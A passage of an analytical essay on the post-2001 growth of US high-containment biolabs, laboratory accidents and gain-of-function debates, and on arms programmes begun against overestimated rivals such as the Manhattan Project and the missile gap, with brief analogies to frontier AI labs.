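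Funding grew fastest, about 32-fold in four years. The number of BSL-4 laboratories grew much more slowly than the usual "5 to 15" suggests, because the 5 were all operating, while the 15 include laboratories under construction and at least one that was only planned. Almost eight years after the letters, only seven were operating. The two GAO counts also start from different groups of five. Rhodes included a small laboratory on the NIH campus in Maryland, while the 2009 report left it out and counted one in Galveston, Texas.

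Nobody knows how many BSL-3 laboratories there were in 2001. Laboratories did not have to register fully until November 2003, so the 2004 baseline already includes two years of building after the attacks. Some of the early growth may also be existing laboratories registering late. The state figures, which doubled in two years, are the best before-and-after comparison.

The number of registered BSL-3 laboratories more than tripled between 2004 and 2008, but the number of people approved to handle select agents rose by only 24%. The average registered site went from about three laboratories to almost six. Some of the new laboratories may not have been staffed yet, and sites could choose whether to count a suite as one laboratory or several. If the Department of Agriculture's laboratories are included, the total grew by a factor of only about 2.3, because their number hardly changed. Dangerous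 work therefore probably grew a lot, but less than the number of registered laboratories did.

All the registration figures exclude laboratories that do not hold select agents. Some owners built laboratories to BSL-3 standards for work they expected to do later, and operated them at BSL-2 in the meantime.

Some expansion would have happened without the letters. Three of the five early BSL-4 laboratories dated from the 1990s, and GAO wrote in 2013 that the expansion had begun then and accelerated after the attacks. SARS would have created some demand too. But NIH's biodefense budget rose by more than $1.4 billion in two years, and an increase anywhere near that size seems very unlikely without the events of 2001.

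### How the total grew without anyone choosing it

Each agency built laboratories for its own mission. NIAID paid for 13 regional BSL-3 laboratories at universities from Hawaii to Massachusetts, and for two BSL-4 laboratories, in Boston and Galveston. States used public health money to build their own. By 2009 NIAID, the Department of Homeland Security and the Army, which was replacing an old laboratory, were each planning or building BSL-4 laboratories at Fort Detrick alone. The number of registered BSL-3 laboratories grew most at universities, from 120 in 2004 to 474 in 2008.

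Each of these decisions could be sensible even if together they produced the wrong number of laboratories. A university deciding whether to accept a grant had no reason to ask how many similar laboratories the country already had. Congress spread the money across several budgets and agencies, so it never had to vote on a total.

GAO asked 12 federal agencies whether it was their job to track all the country's high-containment laboratories, and all 12 said no. None knew how many there were. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture tracked the laboratories with select agents, but required each site to assess only its own risks, so nobody assessed the combined risk. Some intelligence agencies wanted a full list because, after another attack, they would need to know everywhere somebody could have grown the material. In Britain, by contrast, new laboratories had to notify a national regulator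 and obtain its consent or a licence before starting work.

The number of laboratories grew faster than oversight of them. The CDC division that inspected them had 25 inspectors in 2004 and 28 in 2008, while the number of registered BSL-3 laboratories per inspector rose from about 17 to 49. The division's budget fell from $14.2 million to $12.1 million.

More than seven years after the attacks, GAO found no government-wide assessment of how many laboratories the country needed, where they should be or what they should do. It recommended making one body responsible for such an assessment. The White House's National Security Staff replied that this was "not in the best interests of U.S. national security".

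In 2013 GAO looked again and still found no assessment. It turned to the White House's science office, which supported periodic reviews of biodefense research needs but considered a single evaluator for all laboratories too cumbersome. The office also denied that the number of laboratories had grown, which is hard to reconcile with the registration figures. It denied too that growth had increased the overall risk, which raises the separate question of how the accidents compare with the benefits.

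Without an assessment of how many laboratories the United States needed, we cannot conclude that it built too many. It could have had too many of one kind and too few of another. In 2012, after a decade of heavy building, the National Academy of Sciences still found a critical need for a modern BSL-4 laboratory that could hold large animals such as cattle. The Department of Homeland Security had proposed a $1.14 billion laboratory of this kind, but GAO doubted that the budget could cover it. Each frontier AI lab has likewise justified its own growth, and nobody is responsible for deciding how many the world needs.

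### Growth in the rest of the world

High-containment laboratories have since spread well beyond the United States. In February 2023, King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* counted 69 BSL-4 laboratories in 27 countries, of which 51 were operating, three under construction and 15 planned. The total had been 59 two years earlier. The Japan Times (2023) put the number at 25 about a decade before.

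More recent figures are higher, but not necessarily because more laboratories were built. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Muluneh and colleagues that found 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries, but also a World Health Organization figure of only 43. Because there is no international register or common definition, these differences are better evidence of varying counting methods than of growth.

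Counts of BSL-3 laboratories vary even more. Muluneh and colleagues found 3,515 in 149 countries. In a 2022 survey, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched scientific publications for signs of such laboratories and found them in just 57 countries, according to *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness*. Muluneh and colleagues place 47% of their total, or roughly 1,650, in the United States. That is close to the 1,643 that the two American agencies had registered by 2008, so American growth may have levelled off around 2010, although the counting methods differ.

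King's College London also found 57 laboratories that describe themselves as "BSL-3+", meaning that they add precautions to BSL-3 for especially risky work. Europe has 21 of them and North America 19. They most often study highly pathogenic bird flu, and some have also run experiments to make potential pandemic pathogens more virulent or transmissible. No international guidance sets out what the plus sign requires, and little or no research shows that the extra precautions are enough.

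Bioterrorism explains less of the growth abroad than in the United States. King's College London links the worldwide rise in BSL-4 laboratories to both the anthrax letters and SARS, and the latest building boom to COVID-19. Nine countries announced 12 new BSL-4 laboratories after the pandemic began, and five of those countries had never had one. In *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity*, Morse (2025) attributes recent expansion to outbreaks including Ebola, Zika and bird flu.

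Ownership also suggests that public health was a more common motive than defence. Of the 66 BSL-4 laboratories whose owners King's College London could identify, 41 belonged to government public health bodies and only 13 were mainly for defence. But ownership is an imperfect guide to motive, since NIAID, a health agency, built laboratories with biodefense money. Foreign aid makes motives harder still to classify. Garbuglia and colleagues report that the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, whose job is to counter weapons of mass destruction, began working with Kazakhstan in 2010 on a laboratory to monitor dangerous viruses. China helped Sierra Leone build its first permanent BSL-3 laboratory in 2015, in response to Ebola.

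Prestige is harder to identify as a motive because governments seldom cite it. China's national science plans made biotechnology a priority, and *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness* gives this as a likely reason for the country's many BSL-3 laboratories. A history by researchers at Chinese institutions, *Global Safety and Health* (2025), describes a progression towards "large scientific facilities", a term usually associated with telescopes and particle accelerators. Such ambition probably played some part, but public health was also a priority in China after SARS. Many of the world's BSL-4 laboratories are also unimposing. Of the 46 whose size King's College London could establish, 22 had less floor space than a singles tennis court. Outbreaks therefore look like the main reason for recent building outside the United States, with bioterrorism more important in the first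 years after 2001.

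## What laboratory incidents show about the net effect of biodefense

The laboratories built after 2001 made people safer if their vaccines and drugs saved more people than their accidents and insiders killed. If the FBI is right that Bruce Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, an insider had killed five people before the expansion began. Regulators have counted no deaths from accidents at registered American laboratories since then. But several accidents could have been much worse, and officials learned of most of those by luck or from outsiders.

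### What went wrong, and who noticed

On 9 February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University helped with an experiment on *Brucella*, a livestock bacterium that gives people a long, flu-like illness. She was an expert on tuberculosis but had no training in *Brucella*, and her loose safety glasses were adequate only for tuberculosis. Rhodes reports that investigators thought the bacteria entered through her eyes while she was cleaning equipment. CDC inspectors visited 13 days later and found nothing wrong, because nobody yet knew about the exposure. She became seriously ill, and a doctor first diagnosed flu. She later remembered the experiment and got the right diagnosis about two months after the accident.

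The university should have told the CDC immediately, but didn't. In November 2006 GAO's investigators met all the key officials who knew about the case and asked whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent, but nobody mentioned her. The university reported the case in 2007, after an advocacy group demanded its records. The CDC then found unauthorised experiments, missing vials and animals, and blood tests suggesting that several other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The university disputed the tests and stopped reporting such results, arguing that an exposure should count only if the person fell ill.

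SARS spreads from person to person, which *Brucella* rarely does, and it escaped from laboratories three times within a year of the 2003 epidemic. These escapes are the best evidence of what happens when a laboratory worker catches a contagious disease, though they don't count as harm from American biodefense because the laboratories were responding to a natural disease.

The first was in Singapore, where a doctoral student fell ill after working with West Nile virus samples that his laboratory had contaminated with SARS. The Singapore Ministry of Health's *The Review Panel On New SARS Case And Biosafety* (2003) summarises the official inquiry, which blamed poor procedures and found that the student had infected nobody else. In December 2003 a researcher at a military institute in Taiwan caught the virus, flew to Singapore for a conference and began to feel unwell on the day he returned.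 He also infected nobody else. The World Health Organization (WHO) warned that the greatest remaining risk from SARS might come from laboratories, according to UN News' *WHO urges precautions in labs after worker in Taiwan, China, gets SARS*.

The virus did spread after the third escape, in Beijing. Staff at the National Institute of Virology were using SARS virus in an ordinary laboratory because they believed colleagues had killed it, but nobody had checked. At least four workers probably caught the disease there. One of them, a postgraduate student studying a different virus, infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, count 11 cases, including two workers whose earlier infections were discovered only through antibody tests. Doctors recognised the outbreak four weeks after the student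 fell ill, when the nurse did not respond to treatment for pneumonia and suspected tuberculosis. The authorities then quarantined 862 people and quickly stopped the outbreak.

WHO considered the untested virus the most likely cause but could not rule out others. Its recommendations included reducing the number of laboratories that held the SARS virus (Infection Control Today, *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons*, 2004).

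American government laboratories had more experience with dangerous pathogens than Texas A&M, but they made serious mistakes too:

| Incident | What failed | Who was at risk or harmed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC anthrax, June 2014 | Staff sent supposedly dead anthrax to laboratories with less protection | Dozens of CDC staff; nobody fell ill | A worker noticed growth on an old test plate |
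| CDC bird flu, 2014 | A scientist contaminated a mild strain with deadly H5N1, and the CDC shipped it to another laboratory | No people infected; chickens died | The other laboratory investigated the deaths |
| NIH smallpox vials, July 2014 | Nobody had kept track of vials several decades old, two of which held live virus | No known exposure | Staff were clearing a cold room before a move |
| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah, May 2015 | The Army shipped live anthrax as dead for over a decade | Nearly 200 laboratories received it; about 30 people took antibiotics and nobody fell ill | A private company grew live anthrax from a sample |
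| Army institute, Fort Detrick, 2019 | Faults in waste-water treatment and breaches of containment rules | No known release outside the laboratory | CDC inspectors found the problems |
| NIH laboratory, Fort Detrick, April 2025 | Misconduct by contract staff, reportedly including damage to a colleague's protective suit | Officials announced no infections | Officials learned of it late and halted work |

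The CDC's inquiry into the anthrax incident found that senior staff had not approved a written plan for the work. At Dugway, a Defense Department review found live spores in 17 of 33 stored batches the laboratory had labelled dead. Luck limited the harm in both cases, as did the fact that anthrax does not normally spread between people.

The bird flu incident was in some ways more worrying, although it harmed only chickens. The CDC's flu laboratory learned of the mistake in May, but the agency's leaders did not hear about it until July. Anyone who trusted the label could have handled H5N1 with the precautions meant for a much milder virus.

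Routine inspection uncovered only one of these incidents, the one at Fort Detrick in 2019. The others were discovered because someone fell ill, animals died, or a colleague or outsider noticed. Other incidents have probably gone unnoticed. Closing a laboratory also stops its defensive research. The Army's institute at Fort Detrick did not fully reopen until the spring of 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading.

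### How often accidents happen

The Federal Select Agent Program, run by the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, recorded 273 "releases", nine losses and no thefts for 2024. The term "release" includes needlesticks and animal bites that might have infected a worker, so it does not necessarily mean that a pathogen left the building. Employers offered medical checks or treatment to 945 people, none of whom fell ill. In 2023 there were 215 reports, and one worker fell ill.

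Most of these reports have little to do with biodefense. Laboratories not registered to hold select agents, such as hospital laboratories that unexpectedly find one in a patient's sample, submitted 190 of the 273 reports and accounted for 876 of the 945 people. Registered sites reported 83 releases, or roughly nine reports a year for every thousand of the 8,902 people approved to handle select agents.

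Infections are a better measure of danger than the number of reported releases, because they are harder to overlook and depend less on how a regulator defines a release. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites 639 release reports to the CDC from 2004 to 2010. Of these, 11 involved infections, or between one and two a year nationwide. None of the infected people died or infected anyone else.

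Canada's reporting law is unusually broad and also covers many less dangerous pathogens. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) counts 71 incidents affecting 132 people, or 67.5 incidents per 1,000 licences. One person had a confirmed infection and two had suspected infections. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96.6% of the 1,058 people affected between 2016 and 2024 did not become infected.

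Elsewhere, researchers mostly have to rely on published cases. In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) found 309 infections, with eight deaths, and 16 escapes. Half the infections were with one type of salmonella, mostly from an outbreak linked to teaching and clinical laboratories. Only about one in eight involved a pathogen that usually requires a BSL-3 laboratory, and 1% involved one that requires BSL-4.

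The worst escape by far was from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, which used expired disinfectant and infected 10,528 people with *Brucella* in 2019. The factory made animal vaccines, so a list of biodefense laboratories would not have included it.

*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), a later review by some of the same researchers, covers 712 infections from 2000 to 2024. Research laboratories had 276 infections and eight deaths (2.9%), and clinical laboratories had 227 infections and five deaths (2.2%). These death rates are too close to show that research is deadlier, especially since severe cases are more likely to be published.

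These totals can't show whether laboratories are getting safer, because the number of reported accidents depends on three things:

reports = laboratories × accidents per laboratory × share of accidents reported

If a country doubles its laboratories and persuades them to report half their accidents instead of a quarter, reports quadruple even though each laboratory is as safe as before. A very low number of reports may mean that people are hiding accidents, as at Texas A&M. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* found that few countries require laboratories to report accidents.

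The American programme's first annual report recorded 199 possible exposures in 2015, according to SEJ's *First Ever Biosafety Report Details 199 Mishaps With Toxic Agents*. In 2024 there were 273 releases but fewer registered sites, so growth in the number of sites cannot explain the increase. More diagnoses in hospitals and more careful reporting are more likely reasons, though the counting methods may have differed slightly between the two reports.

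The regulators' statement that no worker has died since 2003 also covers only regulated work. Blacksell and colleagues list two fatal plague infections in American laboratories. In the better-known case, a University of Chicago scientist died in 2009 after working with a weakened strain that was exempt from the select agent rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that, outside the select agent rules, no general federal law enforces laboratory safety with penalties, and that federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research.

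### Making pathogens more dangerous in order to prepare for them

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. The researchers, whose work NIH funded, wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so and which genetic changes health agencies should watch for.

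The experiments that made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets are an unusually clear case of people taking up dangerous work because they were worried about the risk, since the researchers created the danger they feared. A US advisory board first asked the journals to leave out key details, then reversed itself in 2012 after seeing revised papers. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such experiments for a year.

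In 2014, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a BSL-3 laboratory working with a highly transmissible flu had a 0.01–0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year. They combined a yearly chance of a laboratory infection of about 0.2%, based on select agent records, with a 5–60% chance that an infected person would start a pandemic. Fouchier replied that his laboratory was far better protected than average, including by sealed cabinets, vaccinated staff and plans to isolate anyone exposed. He calculated that an infection there would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years.

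Fouchier reached this figure by multiplying the protection from each safeguard, which works only if the safeguards fail independently. The incidents of 2004 and 2014 show that one mistake can defeat several safeguards at once. In Beijing, staff took the virus out of the high-containment laboratory because they thought it was dead, so none of that laboratory's barriers protected them. Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure may well be too high, but Fouchier's is very hard to believe.

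The CDC's accidents helped prompt the White House to pause new federal funding in October 2014 for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS (a related coronavirus) more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when its parent department adopted a system for reviewing such proposals before funding them. The reviewers saw only a handful of projects over the next few years, partly because the funding agencies decided which ones to send them. A broader policy, issued in 2024, was to take effect in May 2025.

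In May 2025, the day before a new federal policy on risky pathogen research was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran and in other countries with inadequate oversight. It also paused funding for such research in the United States until the replacement was ready. NIH then halted dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis, and critics complained that the definition was too vague. The White House missed its September 2025 deadline for the replacement policy.

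The order was partly a response to the dispute over COVID-19. Many of the earliest known cases were near a market in Wuhan that sold live wild animals, and investigators later found the virus there in samples that also contained raccoon dog DNA. This supports a natural origin, but nobody has found an infected animal from the market. The Wuhan Institute of Virology studied related bat viruses, partly with NIH money. No public evidence shows that the institute had the virus or a close ancestor before the outbreak, but China has not released all the records investigators asked for.

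Official positions on the origin of COVID-19 differ. The FBI favours a laboratory origin with moderate confidence, and the Department of Energy and the CIA do so with low confidence. In 2023 the National Intelligence Council and four other US agencies favoured a natural origin, also with low confidence. The White House has endorsed the laboratory-leak explanation since April 2025. WHO's advisory group said in June 2025 that the available evidence leaned towards an animal origin but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak. China rejects the claim that the virus leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan.

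### What biodefense research produced

The Ebola vaccine is probably the clearest success. Scientists at Canada's national laboratory in Winnipeg designed it, partly out of concern about bioterrorism, and the US government helped pay for its development. A 2015 trial in Guinea vaccinated some people immediately after a contact fell ill, and none of them developed Ebola ten or more days later. Health workers gave the vaccine to more than 300,000 people during the Congolese outbreak of 2018–2020. In a trial during that outbreak, about 34% of patients given either of two new antibody treatments died, compared with 50% of those given an older one.

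The US government has also bought antitoxins that block the poisons anthrax makes in the body. Regulators approved the first of the new antibody versions in 2012, based on animal tests. Nobody has had to use them against an attack, so their value depends mostly on how likely another attack is.

COVID-19 vaccines saved far more lives than either. A team at Imperial College London estimated that they prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year, though a 2025 study led by John Ioannidis estimated about 2.5 million over more than four years. Biodefense money helped scientists develop the vaccines quickly. The Pentagon's research agency began funding Moderna's work on mRNA vaccines in 2013. Scientists at NIAID and their partners had learned from MERS how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system.

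But much of this work did not need hundreds of new high-containment laboratories. Researchers can study a spike protein without the live virus. Canada's BSL-4 laboratory opened before the anthrax letters, and the Army institute that tested the Ebola vaccine on monkeys was decades old. The new laboratories seem to have helped more with the later stages. Scientists in Galveston, where NIAID had helped build one, tested blood from volunteers in the Pfizer vaccine trials against live coronavirus. Anthrax antitoxins also needed a lot of animal testing in high containment. The larger research budget therefore seems to have mattered more than the number of laboratories, although the extra space probably saved some time.

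### An estimate of the harm

If every laboratory has the same accident rate, expected harm grows in proportion to their number:

deaths per year = N × a × (d + s × q × H)

N is the number of laboratories, and a is the number of infections per laboratory per year. Of the infected workers, a share d die, and a share s catch a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Each such case has a probability q of starting a pandemic, which would kill H people.

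From 2004 to 2010 the United States had an average of roughly 1,250 registered BSL-3 laboratories and a total of 11 known infections, so a is about 1.3 infections per thousand laboratories per year. The review by Dhawan and colleagues suggests that d is about 3%. The table assumes that a pandemic kills 10 million people and that pandemic-capable pathogens cause 2% of infections where some laboratories handle them. Both assumptions are illustrative.

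| Laboratories | Infections per year | Deaths per year, no pandemic-capable pathogens | Deaths per year if q = 0.1% | Deaths per year if q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 (about the 2004 number) | 0.9 | 0.03 | 180 | 9,100 |
| 1,500 (about the 2010 number) | 2.0 | 0.06 | 390 | 19,500 |
| 3,000 | 3.9 | 0.12 | 780 | 39,000 |

The large figures are averages over rare disasters. With 1,500 laboratories and q at 5%, there would be one pandemic about every 500 years.

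Letting some laboratories handle pandemic-capable pathogens multiplies the harm by thousands, while doubling the number of laboratories only doubles it. The most important input is therefore s × q, the chance that an infected worker has caught something that goes on to cause a pandemic, but it is also the least certain. Of the six or so workers who caught SARS in laboratories, one started a chain of infections, which ended after seven more people. But the flu strain that spread around the world in 1977 was so similar to one from the 1950s that many scientists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

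Accidents do little harm at laboratories that work only on diseases like anthrax. At this rate, accidents at even 3,000 such laboratories would kill about one worker every eight years. The stronger objections are that the money might save more lives elsewhere and that an insider could do deliberate harm. That danger probably depends more on how many people have access than on how many laboratories there are, and the number of approved people grew much less after 2004.

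Suppose instead that the pessimistic column is right and the expansion added 800 laboratories. They would cause about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or some 166,000 over the 16 years before COVID-19 vaccines arrived. By the Imperial College estimate, the vaccines prevented about 40,000 deaths a day in their first year, so the extra laboratories would have offset those expected deaths if they had brought the vaccines forward by just over four days. By Ioannidis's lower estimate, they would have needed several weeks. Either is possible, but nobody has shown how much time they saved. If COVID-19 did come from research meant to prevent pandemics, that research caused far more deaths than its contribution to the vaccines is likely to have prevented, though the American laboratories built after 2001 would not be responsible for those deaths.

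The accident rate may also have changed. Experts told Rhodes that new laboratories with less experience would be riskier. NIAID helped pay to build its regional laboratories but left universities to maintain them, and neglected maintenance can let a pathogen escape. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus reached farms near the Pirbright laboratories in England, probably through leaking drains at the site. A disagreement over who should maintain a key pipe may have contributed. Recent figures are encouraging, with one illness from exposure to a select agent in 2023 and none in 2024, but two years are too few to establish a trend.

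A government could greatly reduce the risk while keeping most of its biodefense programme. Very few laboratories make viruses more transmissible, and if those experiments were stopped or tightly restricted, the other laboratories could still test vaccines against anthrax and Ebola. The main loss would be early warning of how a virus might evolve, which health agencies can partly replace by tracking viruses circulating in animals.

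## Arms programmes begun against an overestimated rival

In the 1940s and 1950s, the United States and its allies built weapons at least three times out of fear of a rival that was doing much less than they thought. They feared a German atomic bomb, German germ weapons and a huge Soviet missile force. In 2015, Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the most famous of these programmes, although Google, unlike wartime Germany, was working hard on the technology.

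### Spirals and deterrence

In a security dilemma, steps one party takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, traces the problem to the lack of any authority above states that could enforce agreements between them. A government can't be sure that a peaceful neighbour will stay peaceful, so it arms itself. Its weapons could also be used in an attack, so the neighbour arms too, and both can end up in a conflict that neither wanted.

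In a 1976 book, the American political scientist Robert Jervis set out two models of how wars start. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want security but mistake each other's precautions for hostility, so threats make matters worse. In the deterrence model, one side is an aggressor that mistakes restraint for weakness, so concessions make matters worse. A policy that works in one situation can backfire in the other, according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. A government therefore needs to know which situation it is in, but it can seldom tell from its rival's behaviour, because the same hostile act can come from greed or fear. Jervis thinks scholars have to look in the archives to find out, which governments can't do at the time.

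In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera complains that Jervis never said what a spiral consists of. Van Evera defines it as any conflict that feeds itself. He says that when a security dilemma causes the spiral, a state knowingly takes measures that protect it but also threaten others.

Both models mostly concern a rival's intentions, but what the rival is building also matters. Jervis describes Nazi Germany as a state willing to risk its own survival to reshape the world, so people were right to fear its intentions, but they overestimated its atomic bomb programme.

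### The fear of a German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for years. In a letter written largely by Szilard and signed on 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, also refugees from the Nazis, calculated in 1940 that a bomb might need surprisingly little uranium. Roosevelt approved a serious American effort in October 1941, after a British study concluded that a bomb was feasible.

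The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at the time. Germany had excellent physicists, and *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) describes Germany and the United States as being in similar positions until 1942. In June of that year Arthur Compton, who led the research in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about German work and was assuming that the enemy was as clever as his own side and had started earlier. He also wanted more support for his own project, and this argument was a good way to get it.

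At about the same time, Germany decided against a full-scale effort. According to *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022), its officials expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers for other weapons. They also doubted that anyone else would succeed. German physicists continued to study reactors on a small scale.

The usual defence of the Manhattan Project is that its founders could not have known they were overestimating Germany. Preston (2017) argues that the Allies remained uncertain until shortly before Germany surrendered. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) argues instead that by the summer of 1942 British intelligence knew that heavy water, a material used in some reactors, was going from Norway to just two German addresses, at least one of them purely academic. Even if this popular account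 is right, the shipments could not have ruled out a German bomb, because a bomb made from enriched uranium needs no heavy water.

Wellerstein describes a gradual change in Allied views of the German programme. By the end of 1943 the British had concluded that it was making no real progress. They had a spy in German scientific publishing, could easily account for the movements of the leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of the factories a bomb would require. When they told the Americans, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely but that while doubts remained "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion".

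In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with Germany to build an atomic bomb. By June he was speaking of the race in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of a mission that followed the Allied armies to investigate German research, concluded from captured documents and laboratories that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon. Leslie Groves, who directed the US bomb programme, seems to have become fully convinced of this only in the spring of 1945.

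Groves had a point that failing to see a programme doesn't prove there isn't one. But a search that finds nothing should still lower the estimated risk:

chance of a programme after an empty search = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

Suppose, for illustration, that in 1942 there was a 50% chance that Germany had a full-scale bomb programme, and that the British had a 10% chance of missing it if it existed. Finding nothing by the end of 1943 would have cut the risk to 9%, and another year of equally good, independent searching with the same result would have cut it to 1%. A 9% chance of Hitler getting the bomb would have been a good reason to continue, and 1% a much weaker one. The claim that nobody could have known is therefore strong for 1942, fairly strong for 1943, and weak for the end of 1944.

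### Why the Manhattan Project went on

By then the project had other purposes. In June 1943 Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science administrator, had already discussed with him how the project's emphasis would change if the target were Japan. The project's workforce peaked at nearly 130,000 in June 1944, about six months after the British had ruled out a serious German effort.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British team, recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The remark shocked him, because thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. In *Rotblat Account*, he says that when he learned late that year that Germany had given up its bomb project, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Security officers had accused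 him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and although they admitted their evidence was worthless, they forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving.

Rotblat had already doubted that Germany could win the race. In *Joseph Rotblat*, a biographical account, he says he stayed because the Germans might find a shortcut. Other scientists stayed for different reasons after that fear had gone. Many wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. But Rotblat thought most of his colleagues had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

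The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, three months after Germany's surrender. Ending the war with Japan may have been a good reason to finish the bomb, but it was not why many of the scientists had joined. Makhijani quotes Rotblat as saying that they had never worried about a Japanese bomb. The scientists' fear of Germany had helped create the project, but they had no power to stop it. In July 1945, Szilard and about 70 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman to restrict the bomb's use, but it did not reach him.

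### How the Soviet Union responded

The Soviet Union, then an American ally, reacted to the Manhattan Project, but the Germans never did, because they did not believe anyone could finish a bomb in time. Szilard had urged physicists to stop publishing on fission to keep their results from Germany, and by 1940 American journals were holding papers back. Early in 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, searched the journals for reactions to one of his discoveries and noticed that the leading Americans had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a programme.

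Soviet spies already had better evidence, because sources in London had passed on the conclusions of the British study in the autumn of 1941. The Soviet government restarted its uranium research in September 1942 and soon put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge. Kurchatov used the stolen papers to choose which methods to pursue. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, and Theodore Hall, a young American, later described the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviets while working at Los Alamos.

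Even so, the Soviet programme stayed small until the United States used the bomb. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a committee under Lavrentiy Beria, his security chief, and gave it enormous resources. On 29 August 1949 Soviet scientists tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb.

Belfield says the Soviets caught up in four years only because of espionage. Historians more often estimate that espionage saved them one or two years. Besides what they learned from stolen papers, Hiroshima had shown Stalin that a bomb was worth the cost. Jervis doubts that any reasonable American effort could have persuaded Stalin to do without one while capitalists knew how to make it. The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb eventually, but the American project made it do so sooner.

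Belfield suggests that the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, because the United States spent up to 0.4% of its GDP a year on it, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime. Britain didn't test its own bomb until October 1952, even though its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, so a delay of several years without the project is easy to believe. Belfield also wonders whether control of nuclear weapons would have been easier to negotiate if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. This is possible, but Stalin's successors also wanted the most powerful weapons they could get.

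### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. Americans began to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviets would soon have so many more ICBMs that they could destroy most American bombers on the ground. In December, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) said the Soviet effort had extremely high priority and might even be on a "crash" basis. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* says the 1958 estimate allowed for 500 Soviet ICBMs in 1962, or possibly 1961.

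Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a secret CIA history that the agency later released, compare a forecast adopted in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have:

| Date | Actual launchers | Forecast by most agencies | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
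| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Around 1958, Soviet leaders decided to deploy very few of their first ICBMs and wait for a better model. The first ones were huge and needed fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. American analysts saw the Soviets still testing the old missile and assumed they would deploy it widely.

Meanwhile the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was himself using threat rhetoric (warnings about a danger, true or not) by bluffing about his missiles. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted the claim.

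Fear of Soviet missiles was reasonable in 1957, but the evidence for it soon weakened. A panel of missile experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August there had been only 15. CIA analysts calculated that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but they could not identify any launch site other than the test range. However, spy planes had not covered much of the country, and the flights over Soviet territory ended after the Soviets shot down a plane in May 1960.

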